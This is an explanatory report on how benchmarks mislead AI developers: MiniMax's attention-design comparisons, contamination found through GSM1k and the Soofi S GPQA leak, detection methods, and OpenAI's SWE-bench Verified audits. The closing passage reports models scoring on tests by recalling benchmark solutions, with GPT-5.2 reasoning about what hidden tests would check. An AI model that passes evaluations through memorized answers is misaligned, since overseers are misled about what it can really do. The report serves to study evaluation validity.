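| HELMET, learning from examples in the prompt | 75.8 | 72.7 |
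| MTOB, translation into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| MTOB, translation from English | 44.8 | 27.2 |

In MTOB, a model translates to and from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using reference material in its context. The two rows use different measures of translation quality, so their scores are not comparable. Both scores fell sharply with the sliding window.

If MiniMax had run only the first four tests, the sliding-window hybrid would have tied on three and won the fourth by a tenth of a point. The hybrid was also cheaper, so the company would have had good reason to choose it. The losses of 15 to 18 points on tests further down the table would have become apparent only later, perhaps to customers.

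A test suite that omits an ability therefore tends to favor designs without it, if that ability takes extra memory or computation. Full attention takes both, so a lab that sees no benefit from it in the scores will replace some of it with a less demanding mechanism, test again, and replace more. The lab stops when a measured score falls, but by then an unmeasured ability may have been declining for several rounds. This can happen without dishonest tuning or leaked questions. It also differs from selecting variants that scored well by luck, because testing on new questions of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

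The length of a test matters as much as its subject. A sliding-window layer can pass information beyond its window because the next layer reads tokens that already carry information from earlier ones. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) puts the maximum reach at the window size times the number of layers. With a window of 1,024 tokens, 40 such layers could carry information about 41,000 tokens, enough for the shorter RULER tests but not the longer ones. The useful reach is probably shorter, because the intermediate tokens have to retain a detail before the model has read the question that needs it. The hybrid's remaining full-attention layers can attend to the whole text, but at 128,000 tokens they did not make up for the limited reach of the sliding-window layers.

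The difficulty of a recall test matters too, because a lab could include an easy one in its suite and still miss a large difference in recall. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, a linear-attention model scored 99 to 100, depending on the setting, on the easiest of four needle tests at 2,000 tokens, and full attention scored 100. On the hardest, the linear model scored 2 to 79 and full attention scored 89 to 99.

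MiniMax also fine-tuned both M2 variants on example answers and tested them again:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.3 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing code) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
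| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web research in Chinese) | 32.8 | 28.7 |
| GAIA-103 (tasks for an assistant) | 53.4 | 51.5 |
| XBench-ds (deep search) | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-bench telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

Full attention scored higher on seven of these tests, the hybrid, which needs less compute, scored higher on four, and they tied on one. On the five general tests at the top, the hybrid's average was 0.4 points higher. On the seven agent tests, full attention's average was 2.1 points higher, but its lead falls to about half a point without the telecom tasks.

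Several of the differences are too small to interpret. The gap is two of 103 tasks on GAIA-103 and five of 198 questions on GPQA Diamond. SWE-bench Verified has faults of its own, and even the 4.5-point gap on its 500 tasks is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent. Raschka calls the overall result "more nuanced than a simple win for full attention".

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* attributes the pattern to context length. The hybrid did significantly worse on tasks beyond 32,000 tokens, while on shorter ones the differences were small, with the hybrid sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. The pretraining results support this explanation well because RULER varies the length and keeps the task the same. The agent tests support it less strongly because they differ in many other ways, and the table does not list how much context each one used.

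The experiment's relevance to other labs is also limited because, according to Sun, MiniMax converted a model that had already trained with full attention. Heads that retrieve earlier text form early in pretraining, and further training could hardly change them. The team thought it could keep some of these heads on full attention but would never identify them all. A model that trains with sliding windows from the start might distribute retrieval differently and lose less performance. Sun reports that MiniMax did rule out a simpler explanation for the loss, that the window had cut off the first few tokens of the text. Transformers often direct surplus attention to those tokens and fail badly without them.

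### M3 selects blocks of the text

M3's attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens and computes attention over only some of them. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe the mechanism. The model divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small extra component, the indexer, compares a short query for the current token with a short key for every earlier token, and gives each block the score of its best match:

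score of block *b* = max*ⱼ* (*q* · *kⱼ*) / √*d*, over the tokens *j* in *b*

Using the maximum instead of the average lets a single relevant token bring in a block of otherwise irrelevant text. The layer then picks 16 blocks, always including the one with the current token, and applies ordinary attention to the tokens in them, at most 2,048. It chooses blocks separately for each group of attention heads.

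At a million tokens, the layer attends to about 0.2% of the text, but it saves less computation than this suggests because the indexer still processes every token. If we assume 2²⁰ tokens and index keys of 128 numbers, full attention needs about 17.2 billion operations per token in each layer, compared with 0.54 billion for the indexer and 0.07 billion for attention to the selected blocks. Full attention therefore needs 28.4 times as many operations, which matches the saving that Lai and colleagues report. With these settings, the ratio could never exceed 32, however long the text, because the indexer's work grows at the same rate as that of full attention. M3 saves no memory on the cache, since any block might be needed later.

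Unlike a fixed-state model, this design doesn't have to discard information before the question arrives. If the indexer selects the right block, that block's original keys and values are available. The design can still fail if the indexer selects the wrong block or if the question depends on more than 16 blocks at once.

Picking the top 16 is an all-or-nothing choice, so the ordinary training signal can't improve the indexer. The team instead trained it to predict where the main attention would put its weight. In an early version, this extra objective also affected the rest of the model, and scores on short tasks gradually fell. Lai and colleagues think the model had made its attention simpler, and so easier to predict, instead of the indexer getting better at predicting it. They fixed this by letting the objective change only the indexer.

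### The evidence for sparse attention

To compare the designs, Lai and colleagues trained three models with 109 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each. One used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and the third switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens. The tests again included MMLU and BBH, but there were many more of them, covering code, images, video and retrieval.

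The model trained with sparse attention scored higher than the full-attention model on 24 of the 30 tests in the main comparison, not counting perplexity. The converted model scored higher on 14, lower on 15 and the same on one. Some of the gains with sparse attention are surprisingly large, including 12.8 points on a test of understanding web pages and 4.4 on RULER at 8,000 tokens. Sparse attention may have helped the model learn, as Lai and colleagues suggest, but the comparison has only one training run of each kind, and two runs can differ by chance.

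In a further experiment, the team trained the converted model on longer texts and tested it at 128,000 tokens. The results are the closest to MiniMax's earlier problems.

| Test at 128,000 tokens | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| HELMET, overall | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| HELMET, learning from examples | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| HELMET, ranking and using retrieved documents | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| RULER, overall | 72.0 | 72.1 |
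| RULER, finding common or frequent words | 46.4 | 45.0 |
| RULER, multiple needles | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| RULER, answering questions | 47.8 | 46.8 |
| RULER, tracking variables | 97.8 | 96.8 |

These losses are much smaller than those of M2's sliding-window hybrid at the same length, although the models and training differ. Variable tracking is a simple multi-hop test in which the model follows a chain of assignments through the text. Both models score so high on it that it might not reveal a deficit in harder reasoning. Lai and colleagues name closing the "residual long-context retrieval gap" as a next step.

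MiniMax also measured how well each model predicts the text of agent tasks, which avoids the expense of running long tasks to completion. The perplexities were almost equal. On software engineering tasks, full attention had 1.216 and the model trained with sparse attention had 1.218. But an average over all tokens can hide a loss on a few, as *Zoology* found for recall. If the whole difference came from 1% of the tokens, the sparse model would assign those tokens probabilities about 15% lower on average than full attention would. The difference may equally be noise, and the converted model matched full attention exactly on this measure.

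In a separate experiment with 10-billion-parameter models, the team compared sparse attention with a sliding-window design that attended to the same number of tokens. The sliding-window design had higher perplexity on agent tasks throughout training. This is good evidence that choosing tokens by content is better than choosing them by position.

When it announced M3, MiniMax claimed that sparse attention matched full attention on the "vast majority of capabilities". The published comparison used models with 109 billion parameters, while M3 has about 428 billion, according to MiniMax's model card. The company again relied on smaller models to predict a large one, though they were much closer to the final size than the 28 billion parameters it used for MiniMax-Text-01. The paper tests quality only up to 128,000 tokens, while M3 accepts a million.

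The announcement relies mostly on agent and coding benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, and on in-house tests of building applications and drawing vector graphics. MiniMax also built a simulator of users who change their requests during a session, because it found that existing coding benchmarks often miss this. These tests compare M3 with other companies' finished models, so they can't isolate the effect of its attention. Some also use little context. In BrowseComp, a web-research test, MiniMax's harness deleted the whole history whenever it exceeded 64,000 tokens. LOCA-bench, which MiniMax ran with 256,000 tokens of material, is a better test of long context.

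The software objections of 2025 mattered less for M3. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, supported M3 with prefix caching and speculative decoding on the day M3 was released. Sparse attention makes these features easier to support because it keeps ordinary keys and values. MiniMax reports that M3 reads a million-token prompt more than 9 times as fast as the previous generation and writes its answer more than 15 times as fast.

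### Moonshot keeps linear attention

On the day MiniMax published its reasons for abandoning the linear hybrid, Moonshot, another Chinese lab, published a paper supporting one. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) compares Moonshot's hybrid with full attention, using 48-billion-parameter models each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid scored 73.8 on MMLU, compared with 71.6 for full attention, and 72.9 on BBH, compared with 71.6. Both scored 54.7 on MATH. MiniMax had seen a similar pattern on the same three tests and later decided that it could not trust those results.

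Moonshot also found that, at 128,000 tokens, the hybrid averaged 54.5 across eight long-context scores, compared with 52.2 for full attention. The hybrid learned faster in reinforcement learning on mathematics, the stage where MiniMax had run into precision problems.

Moonshot's design also differs from MiniMax's. It uses three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, and its linear layers can overwrite the value stored under a key and let different parts of their memory decay at different rates. In Moonshot's tests with small models, a ratio of seven to one, as in MiniMax-Text-01, had the same training perplexity as three to one, 9.23. On high-quality text unlike the training data, it was worse, at 5.70 compared with 5.65. A team that looked only at the training figure would have chosen seven to one because it needs less compute. MiniMax's disappointment could therefore be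 specific to its ratio or its linear layer.

Some of Moonshot's results are consistent with MiniMax's concern. In its abstract, *Kimi Linear* claims a sizeable lead on every task, but its tables include ties and losses. The hybrid trailed by 1.7 points on Frames, where questions require facts from several documents, and by 1.1 points on LongBench v2, which tests reasoning over long texts. Gaps of that size could be due to chance, but a multi-hop deficit should appear on tasks like these.

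Other labs have also settled on this ratio. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for each full one, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Moonshot later used its linear layer in Kimi K3, which the company's model site, Kimi, describes as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Three of every four attention layers in K3 are linear, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. K3 shows that a lab can train such a hybrid at very large scale, which MiniMax had doubted was worthwhile in 2025. Moonshot would have to train a second model of that size with full attention to find out whether the linear layers reduced K3's abilities.

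## GSM8K and GPQA Diamond: how far published questions inflate scores

The exams that misled MiniMax are also public, so models may have trained on the questions. The most direct way to measure how much this raises a score is to write a new test the same way, keep it out of training data, and compare results. If a model solves 80% of the published questions and 72% of equally hard new ones, publication has probably added about 8 points. The difficult part is making the new questions equally hard.

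### The ImageNet re-test

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller pictures. Researchers had been tuning models on the same test images for almost ten years. For the new ImageNet test, the team searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the originals, for pictures uploaded at about the same time. Crowd workers checked the labels using the original instructions, and the team drew 10,000 pictures from those that passed.

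Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show:

| Model | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
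| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

AlexNet is the eight-layer network of 2012, and Fisher vectors are one of the methods it displaced.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptation to the old images + difference in difficulty + sampling error

With 10,000 images, the sampling error is about one point, far too small to explain the drop. Adaptation is overfitting to the old images. It should be largest in the newest models, which are the product of the most tuning, so those models should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less than the older ones. A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

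new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

Each point gained on the old images therefore corresponded to 1.11 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost the same as on the original test.

A lower score on a newly written version of a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of contamination or overfitting by itself. The evidence is stronger if people find the two versions equally hard, or if only some models score lower.

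### GSM1k, a fresh copy of GSM8K

GSM8K contains about 8,500 school word problems and was released by OpenAI in 2021. Each problem takes a few steps of basic arithmetic, and 1,319 of them form the test set. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written in the same style. The team worked at Scale AI, which produces training and test data.

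Human annotators wrote the problems without help from language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote new ones with the same number of steps. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This check and a final audit reduced 2,108 drafts to 1,375. The team then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

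Annotators could hardly tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. When asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier, though 14 people are too few to detect a small difference. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, and found almost no gap between their scores on the two tests. That check is weaker because models of that generation solve few such problems.

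The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, as did models in the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families to a lesser extent. Many lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard also dropped substantially, which supports the critics of that ranking. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop. Many weaker models didn't drop either, so harder questions can't be the general explanation.

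For a model that solves 80% of the problems, the difference between its scores on two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A drop of 8 points is five times that, but a drop of 2 points in a single model could easily be due to chance, which is why the pattern within model families matters.

Overfitted models could still solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

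It is tempting to conclude that the leading models had clean training data, but a leak has less effect on a strong model. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of such problems by reasoning, and also remembers the answers to a share *m* of the published ones, whatever their difficulty. Then

score on the published test = *a* + *m*(1 − *a*)

If a model has memorized the answers to 20% of the problems, it gains 8 points if it could already solve 60% of them, but only 1 point if it could solve 95%. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that strong models had seen GSM8K problems but no longer needed to remember them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

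To find out whether memorised text explained the drops, the team calculated how probable each model found the GSM8K test set:

(1/*c*) Σ*ᵢ* log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ₋₁*)

Here *c* is the number of characters in the text, and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Across models, this value rose with the size of the drop, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (The paper's abstract labels the same number as a squared correlation.)

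Some models did not fit this pattern. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL was among the most overfitted models but assigned the test set a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that judged steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training gave it information about GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models assigned the test set a high probability and showed almost no drop in score, although their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems. Leaked text therefore explains only part of the overfitting. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

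Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025. They still had to send the questions to other companies' servers to test commercial models, so they held back some extra problems in case the rest leaked.

### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

Outsiders mostly had to infer models' exposure to GSM8K from their scores. In July 2026 they could find it in the training data of Soofi S, a German–English model from a consortium of German research institutes and companies. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and lists its data source by source. Soofi S has exactly the same architecture as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, a hybrid with 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. The team copied this architecture partly so that comparing the two models would isolate the effect of the training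 data.

One of the largest differences was on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Soofi S scored 43.4% and Nemotron 33.8%. The team at first attributed the gain mainly to the reasoning material in a late phase of pretraining. But that phase also included ten epochs of QA-base, a dataset of reworded benchmark questions in English and German. QA-base was meant to draw only on the questions that the publishers of 25 benchmarks provide for training. The researcher Elie Bakouch inspected the public data and found rewordings of GPQA's test questions in it. Droste and colleagues checked their pipeline, confirmed the finding and revised the report.

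The cause was a misleading label. GPQA has no training portion, but its only set of questions carries Hugging Face's default label, "train". The program that built QA-base selected data by label, so it treated the test questions as training data. The same mistake brought in TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, none of which the team had used to evaluate Soofi S.

QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data in that phase, and nothing in the training curves looked suspicious. The GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Over the same period, scores rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and by 9.0 points on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects.

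Comparing Soofi S with Nemotron on other tests gives a rough idea of the inflation.

| Test | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 33.8 | +9.6 |
| GPQA Diamond in German | 41.9 | 37.4 | +4.5 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 66.9 | 65.1 | +1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.6 | 89.4 | +1.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 75.9 | 74.8 | +1.1 |
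| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 78.8 | 77.8 | +1.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 51.4 | 51.6 | −0.2 |

On the last five tests, Soofi S leads by an average of 1 point. If its genuine lead on GPQA Diamond was about the same, contamination added between 8 and 9 points. This estimate is uncertain because the difference between two models on 198 questions has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The German result adds to the uncertainty, because the gap there was half as large even though QA-base contained more German text than English.

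After ten epochs of training on rewordings of the test, the model's score rose from 34.8% to 43.4%. By the formula above, this corresponds to remembering only 13% of the answers.

Bakouch attributed about 70% of Soofi S's lead over Nemotron to GPQA Diamond. Two numbers in the report are roughly consistent with this. In the main table, Soofi S leads by 1.8 points on the English average, while a figure caption gives a lead of 0.6, presumably without GPQA, which would make GPQA's share two thirds. That share includes any genuine advantage Soofi S had on GPQA, so it does not measure contamination alone.

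In their correction, Droste and colleagues say they removed the GPQA results, recomputed the averages for every model, and withdrew a group of held-out tests that had included GPQA. They also released a corrected version of QA-base and, according to the report, described the incident on its dataset card and the model card. The card for the closed beta, Soofi-Project's *Soofi S Base*, describes the training data at length but not the incident.

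The team's pipeline now accepts only training sets on an approved list, which addresses the original mistake. The team also searches the final mixture for runs of words that appear in its tests, but that search would probably have missed the GPQA questions because they had been reworded.

### Why a text search misses rewordings

This kind of overlap search is the usual safeguard against contamination. *TinyGSM* (2023) used it on 11 million synthetic mathematics problems, removing punctuation and numbers and then looking for runs of words that also occurred in GSM8K's test set. It found 22 problems with a matching run of 13 words and about 38,000 with a matching run of eight, so the result depends heavily on the run length the researcher chooses.

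No setting works well for rewordings. Take these two problems:

- A baker sells 12 rolls to each of 5 customers every morning. How many rolls does the baker sell in a week?
- Five people come into a shop each day and each buys a dozen rolls. How many rolls do they buy in seven days?

Both questions have the same answer, 420, and the same solution steps, but the longest run of words they share is "how many rolls". A search for three-word runs would find this match, but it would also match a large part of the internet. A German translation would share no such run.

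Arena, which runs a public ranking of chatbots, showed that paraphrases and translations can also get past an embedding search. An embedding search turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for similar lists. The researcher again has to choose a threshold, in this case how similar two lists must be to count as a match. A loose threshold flags every problem about a shop, and a strict one misses rewordings.

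Both searches require the training data. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) points out that many developers disclose only part of theirs. Bakouch could not have made the same discovery about most commercial models, so the known cases of contamination probably overrepresent developers who publish their data.

Even when all of a model's training data is available, it can be unclear what counts as a leak. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines the public training data of Olmo 3, an open American model, and finds material that works much like samples from major reasoning benchmarks. Someone who has never seen a benchmark can write a problem very similar to one of its questions. Training on enough of these problems can raise a model's benchmark score without improving its reasoning in general. Deleting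 copies of the test from the training data would not prevent this.

### Looking for traces in the model

Rerunning a public test is a poor way to detect either contamination or lucky selection. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond and found that most developers' reported scores closely matched its own. This is good evidence that developers report their results accurately, but the scores would also match if the models had trained on the questions.

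A tester without access to the training data can use the order of a benchmark's questions to check whether a model has seen the file. The order is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should be no more likely to favor it than any other. Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that compares the probability a model assigns to the whole list in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to many random orders. Without exposure, the published order has a 1% chance of being the most probable of 100. Easy questions or a familiar style can't explain the result, since these are the same in every order.

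However, the tester needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and the model must have read the questions in their original order. *TinyGSM* lists this test among those that detect only exact copies. The test would probably have found nothing in Soofi S, whose developers shuffled their training data and used reworded questions.

Likelihood comparisons, such as the one for GSM1k, need token probabilities too but work regardless of order. Their main weakness is that a model may assign a text high probability because the text is simple or conventional. Training methods also affect the result. Of all the models Zhang and colleagues compared, the base version of Mixtral 8x22B assigned GSM8K the lowest probability and the instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet the two were overfitted to a similar degree.

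A tester who has only the model's answers can change the numbers in the published questions. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the mildest level of such changes to GSM8K increased logical errors by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B, 4 for Mistral 7B, and about 1 for Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o. Phi-3 Mini's logical errors fell by 2 points, although GSM1k had shown overfitting in nearly all Phi models. The two results are compatible, because a model that has memorised the steps of a solution can apply them to new numbers and still struggle with a newly written problem.

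*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's confidence changes when other examples from the same dataset precede the one being tested. The added examples usually raise its confidence on an unfamiliar dataset, but they may disrupt its recall and lower its confidence on one it has memorised. The method separates memorised data from data unlike anything in training. The result is harder to interpret for a model trained on thousands of similar problems, because it falls between these cases.

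Testers can also compare a model's scores on questions that appeared before and after its training data ends. Researchers have widely taken lower scores on the later questions as a sign of contamination, an interpretation that *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) re-examines. The ImageNet re-test suggests another possible explanation, that the later questions are harder.

To evaluate such methods, researchers need models whose exposure to the test questions they know. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) created some from Llama 2 7B, Gemma 4 E2B and Pythia 12B. It first trained each model on general instructions and GSM8K's practice problems to get a clean version. It then continued training with 660 of the 1,319 test questions mixed in, and left out the other 659 as a control. It also trained another set of models on rewordings of the test questions, with the same numbers and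 answers.

This design also helps to test methods meant to undo contamination. The researchers look at the probabilities for each question as well as the average score, because a correction could return the average to the clean model's level by making the model fail on questions it used to solve, while leaving the leaked answers memorized.

### Whether rankings survive

Moritz Hardt has studied why benchmarks drove progress despite their faults, according to Quanta Magazine. Part of his answer is that a benchmark can still rank models correctly when its absolute scores are wrong. The ImageNet re-test is good evidence for this. Scores fell by the equivalent of about five years of progress, but a researcher who used the old test to choose between two models would usually have picked the better one for the new images, unless the old scores were nearly tied.

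The formula for memorised answers helps to explain when this works. It can also be written as

score on the published test = *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*

If *m*, the share of answers a model remembers, is the same for every model, the differences between their scores shrink but their order stays the same. If *m* varies, the order can change. A model that can solve 60% of the problems and remembers the answers to 15% of the rest scores 66%, ahead of a model that can solve 65% and remembers none.

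Conditions on ImageNet were fairly equal because researchers mostly trained on the same public images, and the test images influenced the models only through choices of design and settings. Language model developers, by contrast, collect their own data, and some filter it more carefully than others. On GSM8K, inflation ranged from zero to about 8 points, so the test can't reliably rank two models a few points apart if only one is overfitted.

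Contamination may have raised Soofi S's rank on GPQA Diamond. It came second among five models with downloadable weights, behind Qwen3.5 35B-A3B at 50.0% and ahead of Ministral 3 14B at 40.9%, Gemma 3 27B at 35.9% and Nemotron at 33.8%. If it would have scored about 35% without contamination, it belonged in fourth place. Droste and colleagues report that removing GPQA did not affect their other rankings. Averaging over many tests keeps a leak in one of them from changing the order, but the leak can still change the size of the lead, which the team needed to judge its German–English data.

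Averaging helps less when the training data resembles many tests. QA-base also contained legitimate practice questions from many benchmarks. Droste and colleagues compare it to the benchmark-based material used to train Olmo 3 and Nemotron. A comparison between these models therefore has no baseline without such practice.

One remedy is to fine-tune every model on a task's training questions before testing it. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* cites earlier work in which models scored more consistently after this step. Fine-tuning can even out the models' familiarity with the format, but a model that has memorised test answers keeps that advantage. It also requires access to the weights and a separate set of training questions, and GPQA has no such set.

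The differences between the top GPQA Diamond scores are now too small to matter much. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* no longer covers new models because the benchmark is saturated. As of September 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. First and third place are one and a half questions apart, so two remembered answers could reverse their order.

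## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: coding tests built from public code

GPQA's test questions reached Soofi S through a misleading label. SWE-bench, a programming test, is vulnerable to contamination even without such a mistake, because its tasks come from popular open-source projects whose repositories contained the solutions before the benchmark existed. This can make scores too high. Its grading has also rejected many correct answers, which can make scores too low.

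### From a resolved issue to a scored task

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Each task began as an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer resolved with a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The pull request contains the fix, called the gold patch, and new tests that confirm the fix works. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the change, but not the gold patch or the new tests.

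The harness applies the model's change and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, so a failure means the model's change broke something else. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

This method turns years of ordinary programming work into automatically graded tasks. But the developers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion, and other correct fixes may fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The developers decided to phase the setting out, and their test requires a warning in the exact words they agreed on in the pull request. A model fails the test if it makes the setting work,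 which is a reasonable reading of the report, or if it phases the setting out but words the warning differently.

A test that rejects correct solutions could make a model look less autonomous, and so less risky, than it is. This mattered to OpenAI because its Preparedness Framework, its rules for tracking catastrophic risks from its models, treated the ability to complete programming tasks without help as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy.

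OpenAI therefore hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them reported a serious problem. The developers marked 38.3% of the issues as underspecified and 61.1% of the tests as ones that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many as possible that would take a developer over an hour, and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, along with all the reviewers' ratings.

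GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set with the best available harness, compared with 16% of the original. The new set contained more easy tasks, which explains some of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

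### The February 2026 audit

SWE-bench Verified became a standard benchmark to report in model launches. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations or by flaws in the test. It published its findings on February 23, 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

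OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them (35.5% of those audited), the tests were too narrow, requiring a particular implementation and rejecting others that worked. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide, checking for features that the task description did not mention. The remaining seven (5.1%) had other problems.

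One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. It includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a codebase. The issue asks pyreverse to read type hints, so that for the line `def __init__(self, a: str = None)` the diagram would show `a : String`. A model could do this by adding a few lines to the existing code. The developers instead put the new logic in a separate function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name:

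`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

This name does not appear in the issue. If a model calls its function `read_type_hint`, or writes no separate function, Python stops at this line with an import error and runs none of the tests in the file, so the model gets no credit even if its diagrams are correct.

One wide test comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A pull request fixed three issues with the function `nthroot_mod`, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them, a missing root. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

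The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are more common among those. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass those.

### What the models remembered

If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible to solve from the description alone, no model could honestly score above 83.6%. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, lists a later score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That is 475 of the 500 tasks, so the model must have solved at least 57 of the flawed ones. OpenAI had described those tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so the model could have solved some by correctly guessing a function's name. The other likely explanation is that it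 remembered solutions from its training data.

OpenAI first saw signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the hidden tests would check the new behavior. Django's release notes list the parameter under version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's ordinary documentation without seeing the benchmark, so filtering training data for a canary string would not have helped.

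To look for memorized tasks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, gold patch and tests, then had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. It could change its approach after each answer, or write the opening words of an answer for the other model to continue. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. Because GPT-5 knew the solution and could leak it in a question, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples.

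OpenAI found that all three models could reproduce a fix or parts of a task description from memory for at least some tasks. The published examples differ in strength:

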